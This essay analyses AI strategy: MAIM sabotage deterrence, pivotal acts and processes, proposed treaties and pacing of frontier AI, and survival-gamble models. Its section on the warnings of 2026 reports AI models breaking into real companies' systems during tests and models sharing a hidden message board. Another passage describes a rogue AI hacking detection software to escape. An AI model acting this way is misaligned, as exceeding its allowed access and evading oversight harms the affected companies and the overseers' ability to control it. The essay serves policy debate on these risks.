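A government has more ways than a company to stop a rival it fears. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports on Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to keep the leader from deploying its AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at the research organization RAND about how the US government might respond to AGI. Participants who believed that the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Such exercises show what players find reasonable, which is weak evidence of what real leaders would do.

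*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a policy on this reaction. Suppose the United States starts a crash project to build superintelligence and gain a monopoly on power. China would be in danger if the project lost control of its AI, and at the mercy of the United States if the project kept control. China would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project in either case, as would the United States if the roles were reversed.

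The project's motives make little difference to this reasoning, because outsiders would find it hard to tell preparations for a benevolent pivotal act from preparations to conquer the world. Soares wants whoever ends the acute risk period to give up control afterwards, but Chinese officials could not verify that the people in charge would do so.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They describe a ladder of increasingly severe responses:

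1. Spies read an AI project's messages and learn what it is doing.
2. Saboteurs secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike those buildings.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this position, without any treaty, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build. The United States seriously considered a similar preventive attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear program.

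*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes making the standoff more stable by putting data centers far from cities and telling rivals in advance which actions would provoke which responses. States would also agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Inspections would let each side distinguish an ordinary AI service from an attempt at superintelligence. The standoff would last only until states found a safer arrangement.

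If threats of sabotage work as a deterrent, no state can carry out a pivotal act alone, because rivals will sabotage its project before the AI is powerful enough to protect it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual threats have an advantage over racing because they slow both sides. But it warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and secret sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

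The secrecy and security that Yudkowsky demands protect the AGI from thieves, but they also prevent a rival government from checking what the project is doing or disabling it with less force. Tighter security therefore gives a frightened rival more reason to use missiles.

### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence and doubts that MAIM meets them. Deterrence needs a "red line" that rivals can see and that nobody can reach superintelligence without crossing. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at fully automated AI research, with thousands of AIs designing their successors, but Abecassis considers that very late to react. AI already helps researchers a little more with each new model, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack.

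The plan for inspections is also circular, because threats of sabotage are supposed to make rivals accept inspectors, but a state needs inspectors to know when its threat applies. The state could instead threaten other targets, such as unrelated industries, but that would make a wider war more likely.

Abecassis also thinks sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the exercises he has seen, the United States and China often secretly sabotage each other's AI projects, and both continue at a slower pace.

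A delay may not deter a state that believes its survival is at stake. Suppose, for illustration, that a state values dominance at 100 and a ruined project at −10. If it goes by expected value, it will race unless sabotage has more than about a 91% chance of stopping it. A cautious leadership might give up at a lower chance, as Abecassis acknowledges, but a frightened one might not. He would rather draw the line much earlier, at chip production or large concentrations of computing power, which inspectors can see.

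In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold focuses on mistakes by intelligence agencies. A state that sees a rival stockpiling chips might attack a national cloud computing service by mistake. Or it might watch the chips and miss a better algorithm. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its developers had needed far less hardware than the officials expected. Arnold also fears that states could fall into the spiral of first strikes that Herd describes among owners of AGIs. This spiral works like the two-company example, except that each side attacks instead of speeding up.

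Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They also point out that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions whether either superpower could gain a decisive lead when they are only months apart. If not, they would have little reason to attack each other.

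*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotaging it as self-defence. A lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AIs do all the research, and they expect that stage to last months or years, long enough for rivals to respond. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact red lines. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation, yet no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid.

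They are persuasive on vague red lines, but less so when they defend MAIM by arguing that the danger already exists. A race may already tempt states to attack, but a doctrine under which they prepare attacks and leave their own data centers exposed could strengthen or weaken that temptation. It should weaken the temptation if states can see each other's projects clearly and stop them without killing anyone. Arnold's and Abecassis's objections are about those two abilities.

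### Where the idea stands in 2026

*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (Delaney, 2025) reviews the criticism that had built up by the end of 2025. It separates the prediction that states will sabotage each other from the recommendation that they should. For the prediction to come true, China must expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (about 70% likely, by Delaney's estimate), China must then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage (60%), and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Delaney therefore gives the prediction a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%.

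The recommendation depends on values as well as probabilities. Delaney notes that somebody who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while somebody who fears nuclear war more would not. Supporters of MAIM would want AI companies to leave data centers open enough for foreign governments to monitor and hack, whereas supporters of an American race would want companies to harden them.

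RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives that rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI weapons. The strategy is meant neither to win the AI race nor to slow it. If a country can survive a rival's breakthrough, it has less reason to attack first. This resilience would help only if defence against advanced AI is possible, a point on which Tyre and Christiano disagree.

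*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, models the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the simplest one, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will keep states from racing, but in Root's game the two countries carry it out. The possibility of decisive new weapons or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes more feasible when Root adds dangers that build up for both countries as they advance, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

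## Reaching the same outcome through many actors

Critch opposes one company or state forcing a new order on everyone else, but he agrees that the world has to change course. In June 2022, two months after criticizing pivotal-act intentions, he proposed another way to change it in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He calls the large change a pivotal outcome. It comes about through a pivotal process if several states and companies each contribute to it.

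Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure. A network of emitters can also use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any computers that seem to be running rogue AI. Some institutions could design and build the emitters while others installed them in various countries. Critch admits that the example needs many more details before it would make humanity safe, but he asks readers to assume it would work because he is interested in how it could come about.

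Critch thinks a process is safer than an act because it can happen piece by piece instead of changing the whole world at once. He also thinks it is easier because no project has to frighten its rivals. He doesn't predict that humanity will succeed, however.

A process needs help from people who are not yet worried. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch expects them to change their minds because a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it has AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and the outsiders can then help to regulate AI. One commenter answered that advocates of unilateral acts have considered this possibility but are much more pessimistic about convincing global institutions, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan.

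### Yudkowsky's challenge

Yudkowsky told Critch to start by getting a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus or other pathogen more infectious or deadly in order to study it. He wrote that a ban should be "vastly simpler" than getting humanity to build devices that can shut down its own computers. He added that he would change how he spoke about pivotal acts if Critch managed the harder task.

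The challenge is strong because the circumstances favored a ban. Few laboratories do this work, little money depends on it, and the world had just been through a pandemic that some people suspected began in a laboratory. AI companies are far richer, and governments see AI as a source of national power. The United States has restricted its funding of the riskiest experiments, from 2014 to 2017 and again from 2025, but no worldwide ban exists.

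But AI is easier to restrict in one respect. Training a leading AI model takes large data centers, which inspectors can find, whereas a small team can alter a virus in an ordinary-looking laboratory. The failure to ban gain-of-function research is therefore better evidence about political will than about enforcement. That evidence is discouraging, because even a pandemic that killed millions did not lead to a ban.

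Yudkowsky also attacked the AI immune system for being vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Leaving out such details can easily make a plan sound less frightening. Yudkowsky explained that he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

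Other readers supplied some of the missing details, which raised concerns. One pointed out that a non-nuclear pulse weapon probably needs a chemical warhead, so an "emitter" would be more like a missile. If the system mistook an innocent data center in China for a rogue AI, it might fire on another country. Another reader argued that software able to recognize rogue AIs would have to be complex and frequently updated, so a clever AI could probably hack it. The AI could then keep the alarm quiet until it had moved to computers the pulses could not reach.

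These objections apply more to the example than to processes in general. But they show that dividing up the work doesn't remove the need for force, because somebody still has to decide when to fire the emitters. If each country controls only the emitters on its own territory, the arrangement is much easier to accept, but a rogue AI can shelter in any country that refuses to take part.

### Trading technical ability against political ability

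A commenter on Critch's first post suggested thinking of every plan as a mixture of technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political ability, while someone with unlimited political power could order everyone to stop developing AI and would need no AI of their own. Neither extreme is plausible, so a realistic plan needs some of both, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other.

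Some invented numbers show why a mixture might be better than either extreme. Suppose that a plan to stop dangerous projects works only if both its technical and its political parts succeed:

| Plan | Technical part succeeds | Political part succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company melts the world's GPUs | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Governments agree a halt without help from AI | 95% | 4% | 3.8% |
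| Governments agree a halt with help from weak AI | 60% | 15% | 9% |

In the mixed plan, a fairly weak AI might demonstrate the danger to officials, secure the computers that inspectors use, or help inspectors check that nobody is cheating. The plan does best here because this help raises the chance of political success from 4% to 15%. If the help raised that chance only to 5%, the mixed plan would succeed 3% of the time and governments would do better without the AI. The plan's advantage therefore depends largely on how much political difficulty a safe AI can remove. Yudkowsky thinks it can remove very little, while Christiano thinks it can remove a lot.

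The commenter also argued that developers should make an AI as weak as its job allows, just as a phone app should have as few permissions as possible. Political help lets them use a weaker AI, which is easier to align and test.

Preparation also matters. A shock such as COVID-19 may change officials' priorities, the commenter wrote, though it doesn't make them any cleverer. Somebody who already had vaccine factories, trial designs and contacts at the US drug regulator when the pandemic began would have found it much easier to get a vaccine approved quickly. Similarly, people who want governments to restrict AI after an accident would benefit from having the rules and inspection methods ready beforehand.

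### MIRI's move from research to policy

MIRI has moved from one end of this trade-off almost to the other. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. It turned to alignment around 2003, when Yudkowsky concluded that greater intelligence would not automatically make an AI more moral. In 2017 it started a large new program of technical research, but by the end of 2020 Soares had reported that the program had largely failed.

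In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it much better and could keep it out of careless or malicious hands. MIRI explained that until recently it had put much more hope in a solution that used aligned AI, because an international agreement would so obviously be difficult.

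It had changed its mind because it had lost more of its hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and his article was the most-read on the magazine's website for a week. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year, the majority leader of the US Senate opened a meeting on AI by asking everyone present how likely they thought doomsday was.

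MIRI still considered its policy work very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. Christiano had compared the two routes in the same way, and MIRI now agreed with him that politics had the better odds. One staff member disagreed, arguing that MIRI would do more good in the long run through research that supported regulation, such as work on safety standards.

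MIRI proposed an "off switch" in case governments were not ready to halt AI development. Governments would build the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field, and decide later whether to use them. In 2025, MIRI's researchers made building an off switch their preferred course, followed by an international halt. This requires less of politicians than an immediate halt, because they only have to want the option of stopping. But an AI that improves quickly could leave them very little time to use it.

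### What a halt would require

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose depends most on the United States and China, which would lead the coalition. These two countries have most of the leading developers, and neither could safely stop while the other continued. Other countries would matter more over time, because a developer could move abroad to escape the rules.

Neither side trusts the other, so each would have to verify where the other's AI chips are and what people are using them for. A modern AI chip can perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that speed, a thousand chips would take about a month to reach the treaty's absolute limit of 10^24 operations, and a hundred would take only three days to reach 10^22, above which developers need approval. Inspectors would therefore have to keep track of fairly small collections of chips as well as the giant data centers.

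The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This restriction is probably the hardest to enforce, because a researcher can think of a better algorithm without using any chips.

If a halt of this kind lasted long enough for people to solve alignment, it would also be pivotal. But for rivals, it differs from a unilateral act because the main parties agree to it in advance and can check that the others are complying. It also doesn't require any of them to build a dangerous AI first, so a failed attempt would not itself release one.

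Countries outside the coalition might see less difference. If one of them insisted on training a superintelligence, the coalition would have to persuade it, punish it or use force, and Yudkowsky's questions about violence would apply to the coalition too.

Axios reports that the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 would also require more transparency from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries.

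#### Starting with one country

International agreements can take years, so some people would begin with national rules. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week after the employees' letter of July 2026, describes four ways for the US government to slow its own companies:

1. Pause all improvement of the leading models for a time. Companies could, for instance, have to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
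2. Let them continue, but require them to spend perhaps 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish.
3. Allow them to use AI for AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier.
4. Have independent assessors estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and forbid it to exceed a limit.

The publication rule discourages companies from passing off research that makes AI more powerful as safety research. Auditors would struggle to tell the two apart, but a company that has to publish its results gains little by cheating, because it pays for the work and its competitors get the benefit. The AI Futures Project concedes that too much openness could make the safety research less useful, since companies would not want to test their secret methods in public.

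The fourth option is the most flexible, but it could still permit enormous risks. The AI Futures Project gives the example of limiting each company to about a 1% risk of catastrophe a month. If three companies ran that risk for seventeen months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^51, or about 40%. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure once in a billion flight hours. The 1% limit is so loose because the example assumes that the United States is trying to stay ahead of China without an agreement, and that going at full speed would carry a 75% risk.

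A slower American industry would also slow China somewhat, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer secrets to steal. These proposals partly address Yudkowsky's complaint about vagueness. They specify who would check what, and a government could carry them out without attacking anyone.

### The warnings of 2026

Critch had imagined companies deliberately showing outsiders what their AIs could do. In the summer of 2026, outsiders found out by accident when OpenAI's models, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators then learned that for months OpenAI had been training models that shared what amounted to a message board. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the discoveries left many people far more alarmed.

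Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

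#### What companies and governments did

Anthropic made the most visible concessions. It gave outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment first. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. A commenter noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving AI to making it safe.

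The White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It also issued an accord encouraging other companies to accept outside evaluators, as Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026).

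The government had already shown that it could act faster. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The AI Futures Project is therefore probably right that the government could slow American companies with little preparation. But the withdrawal was brief and came too early to be a response to the summer's break-ins.

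#### What they only proposed

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no means of slowing everyone together. Their proposal is very close to MIRI's off switch, although it came from people who build AI. One signatory warned that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

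OpenAI supported the letter and agreed that the world may at some point need to control the speed of AI progress, as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later suggested that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI better. One limit would use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call the idea good but easy to cheat. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was.

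In his November plan, Amodei proposed legislation that would require companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators in, and would allow the government to block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

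Critics doubt that companies would restrain themselves without such laws. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators with bank regulators. Banks listen to their regulators because the government can punish them severely, but an evaluator invited in by a company has no such power. Karpf also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale.

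Congress had three major proposals before it by early December, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's plan because it would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast AI improves.

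On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the two most important parties would at least be present for the talks. But the proposal contains no limit on training and no way of inspecting chips.

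#### How well the warnings worked

Critch's prediction has come partly true. Within months, people who had shown little interest in controlling AI development were drafting bills and calling for treaties. But the incidents were not the only reason. The employees' statement cites the approaching automation of AI research as its reason for concern and does not mention break-ins.

So far, Yudkowsky's pessimism has also held up. By early December, no government had set a binding limit on how powerful an AI its companies could train. A few months is a short time for a legislature, and the break-ins did little lasting damage, so this is weak evidence about how governments would respond to a worse incident.

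In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks lobbying the federal government for a pause would become one of the most promising strategies after an incident about ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Until then, he recommends persuading the companies directly or lobbying the state of California. He expects superintelligence around early 2028 if nothing slows it down, and he thinks that in many of the dangerous cases a pause or drastic slowdown has to begin within six to twelve months.

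On that schedule, the three bills could easily come too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until the middle of 2028.

### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic's delay was the clearest case of a company giving something up, but the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

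The figure comes from a computer model of AI progress described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the model, AI first automates coding, then acquires "research taste" (the judgment to pick promising experiments), and finally improves itself in an intelligence explosion. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. A restriction causes a long delay only if it interrupts this loop.

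Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks barely slows Anthropic's progress. Its researchers can keep testing algorithms and improving existing models with the help of the best AI they already have, and what they learn will make the next model better when they train it. Losing two to three days out of 42 means that about 94% of progress continues.

Amodei's waiting periods affect the loop more directly, because they keep each new model out of AI research for a while. Anthropic has promised to try a wait of 14 days. Lifland estimates the effect if companies applied the waits to every new model, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same organization's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

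| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The total delay can exceed a single wait because the wait applies again to each new AI model. The delay is still modest, Gould and Bostock explain, because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two, but in this model of the delay, his 60-day wait gains about a third of a year.

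These numbers are medians from very wide ranges, and such forecasts have a poor record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. But the difference between the two measures is easier to trust than the exact number of days, because it follows from what each measure allows to continue. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) reaches a similar view of Anthropic's promise with much simpler arithmetic. He supposes that self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude. Even if all research stopped during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be only 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour when the only safe choice is to stop.

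When one company slows down alone, the time the world gains is also limited by that company's lead over its nearest rival. Suppose that the leader would build a dangerous AI on day 600 and its nearest rival on day 660. If the leader delays by 30 days, the world gains 30 days, but if it delays by a year, the world gains only 60 days, because the rival gets there first.

Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so none of them could gain much more time than that by slowing down alone. If they all slowed down together, they could gain only as much time as their lead over China, which he says is rarely more than six to twelve months. The world would gain more time if Chinese companies also slowed down because they lacked American models to copy.

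Small steps can still be worth taking for other reasons. Better security makes models harder to steal. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly as practice for longer ones. Amodei hopes that rivals will imitate Anthropic, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Imitation may work less well for delays, since a rival can copy a safety method without giving up much but gets ahead by refusing to copy a delay.

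Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Neither any American company nor the United States as a whole has a lead that long, so he concludes that China probably has to take part. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race no matter what, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

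## When a gamble raises the chance of a good outcome

People who doubt that the United States and China will ever agree on a halt sometimes conclude that only a long shot can save humanity. In a LessWrong discussion, a user called faul_sname presented a rule about when start-ups should take long shots as conventional wisdom. Under this rule, a company that will run out of money on its present course should take wild bets, while one on course to become profitable should not stake much of its value on a single bet, even one with good odds.

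The discussion's example was FedEx. Priceonomics tells the story from the memoir of Roger Frock, the company's chief operating officer in the early 1970s. FedEx had $5,000 left and needed $24,000 on Monday for the next week's fuel. Its founder, Fred Smith, had just failed to get money from the defense contractor General Dynamics. He flew to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack. When Frock asked how he could have risked the last of the money, Smith replied that it made no difference, because the planes could not have flown without fuel.

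Smith's reasoning was sound, because a bet can lower the average result and still raise the chance of survival. In a fair game, the chance of turning $5,000 into $24,000 is at most 5,000/24,000, or about 21%, and casino games usually have worse odds, so the trip would lose money on average. But keeping the $5,000 gave the company almost no chance of flying on Monday, and the trip gave it up to one chance in five.

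The win kept FedEx going for only a week. The company survived the next few months because it borrowed money and employees put off cashing their paychecks. It then raised more than $50 million in investment and loans. Fox Business' *How Fred Smith rescued FedEx from bankruptcy by playing blackjack* quotes Smith as saying the $27,000 "wasn't decisive".

The start-up investor Paul Graham (2015) calls a company "default alive" if it will become profitable before its money runs out, assuming that expenses stay constant and revenue keeps growing as it has lately. Otherwise it is "default dead". About half the founders Graham talks to don't know which kind they have. Graham mainly advises founders of default-dead companies to stop hiring so fast and improve the product, rather than to gamble. Strategies that will either save a company or destroy it suit investors, who own shares in many companies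 and can afford to lose some of them, whereas founders want above all to survive. Humanity is in the founders' position because it has only one world.

### Whether humanity is on course to survive

faul_sname asked which kind of company humanity resembles if nobody builds transformative AI. One person gave humanity a 90% chance of surviving for many millennia. Another thought it would almost certainly last several more decades, and so favored a global pause. Others replied that humanity may be on course to live but every individual is on course to die. Most people care more about their own lives than about the distant future, so they might support large risks to get an AI that could end aging.

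Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turns this idea into a calculation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching a superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching it raises life expectancy if

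(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is based on counting 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Many people would value the later centuries less. Suppose a life of L years is worth L^(1−γ), where a higher γ means extra years lose value faster. Bostrom takes γ = 0.26 as a typical value from health economics, which would lower the limit to about 93%. With γ = 0.9, the limit would be 30%.

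The calculation also leaves out everyone who has not been born. In an earlier paper, Bostrom (2003) counted all the people who might ever live, and concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. People who agree about the danger of AI can therefore disagree about whether to take the gamble, depending on whether they count future people.

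Even if only people alive today matter and the risk is below 97%, waiting for the risk to fall can be better than launching the AI at once. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, he finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, but longer if the initial danger is very high and research is slow. He also favors testing the AI during the delay and waiting longer if it fails the tests.

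These comparisons are between building superintelligence and not building it. For someone who thinks companies will build it anyway, the default already includes superintelligence, and the gamble is a plan, such as a pivotal act, that might make the result better or worse. Such a person can consistently believe that humanity would survive without AI but is failing on its actual course.

### A model with a survival threshold

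The start-up rule follows from a simple model. Suppose that the result of a plan follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and spread s, and that humanity survives if the result exceeds a threshold t. The chance of survival is

P = Φ((m − t)/s),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and spread 1 falls below z.

A gamble increases s, which moves (m − t)/s closer to zero and therefore moves P closer to 50%. This raises P if m is below the threshold t, where P was less than 50%, and lowers it if m is above t, where P was more than 50%.

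Gambles usually have a cost as well. A project that hurries has less time for tests, and one that threatens its rivals loses their cooperation. The table gives the chance of survival when a gamble doubles the spread from 1 to 2, both when it is free and when it lowers the mean by one unit:

| Starting position | No gamble | Free gamble | Gamble that costs one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units below the threshold | Φ(−2) = 2.3% | Φ(−1) = 15.9% | Φ(−1.5) = 6.7% |
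| One unit above the threshold | Φ(1) = 84.1% | Φ(0.5) = 69.1% | Φ(0) = 50% |

A gamble that doubles the spread s and lowers the expected outcome m by c units raises the chance of a good outcome only if (m − c − t)/(2s) > (m − t)/s, where t is the threshold for a good outcome. This simplifies to t − m > c, so the expected outcome without the gamble must be more than c units below the threshold.

Nobody knows for certain which position humanity is in. Let p be the probability that it is in the bad one. The costly gamble then gains 6.7 − 2.3 = 4.4 percentage points with probability p, and loses 84.1 − 50 = 34.1 points with probability 1 − p. It pays if

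4.4p > 34.1(1 − p),

which means that p must be above 34.1/38.5, or about 89%. For the free gamble, the gain is 13.6 points and the loss is 15, so p only has to exceed about 52%.

Someone at the 89% break-even point would give humanity about a 12% chance of survival without the gamble. In this model, the gamble therefore makes sense only for people who put the chance of catastrophe above about 88%. Geoffrey Irving puts it at about 50%, so he should refuse, because the gamble would cut the chance of survival from 50% to about 32%.

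A gambler may need to be even more certain of being in the bad position if that position is more desperate. If it is four units below the threshold instead of two, the costly gamble raises the chance of survival there from 0.003% to 0.6%. That is about a 200-fold increase but a gain of only 0.6 percentage points, so the gambler would have to be about 98% sure of being in that position to justify risking the 34 points.

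The exact figures depend on invented distances, and the model assumes that a gamble stretches the good and bad sides of the bell curve equally. A reckless plan might add many new ways to fail and hardly any new ways to succeed. Even people who are certain of failure would then gain almost nothing from it. Yudkowsky opposes desperate schemes despite his pessimism.

### When several projects gamble

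One participant in the start-up discussion pointed out that a company needs coordination to take a big gamble. If several employees make independent bets, their wins and losses average out and the company's overall result becomes more predictable.

The same participant saw that gambles by AI projects do not average out this way. Suppose that each project has a 10% chance of keeping control of its AI, and that one loss of control is enough for disaster. If n projects gamble independently, the chance that all of them keep control is 0.1^n, which is 10% for one project, 1% for two and one in 100,000 for five. A project that considers only its own 10% would badly overestimate humanity's chances.

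Having more projects gamble would help if failures were harmless and one success were enough. Ten projects, each with an independent 10% chance, would then have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of at least one success. Proponents of a pivotal act instead imagine that the first project to succeed stops the others before they try. Humanity's chance then stays at 10%, because everything depends on the first attempt. It would also stay near 10% if all the projects used the same alignment method, since they would mostly succeed or fail together.

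### The unilateralist's curse

The projects also have to decide whether to gamble at all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a group of well-meaning people will take harmful actions too often if each of them can act alone.

Suppose that N groups can each take an action whose true value to the world is V. Each group's estimate equals V plus a random error with cumulative distribution F, and a group acts if its estimate is positive. When V is negative, a single group correctly holds back with probability F(−V). The chance that at least one group acts is therefore

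1 − F(−V)^N.

If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a single group acts by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one group does so is about 50% with four groups and 58% with five.

The groups are right on average, but the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the goods' value. In 1859, many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one, Thomas Austin, to think it was a good idea. The rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

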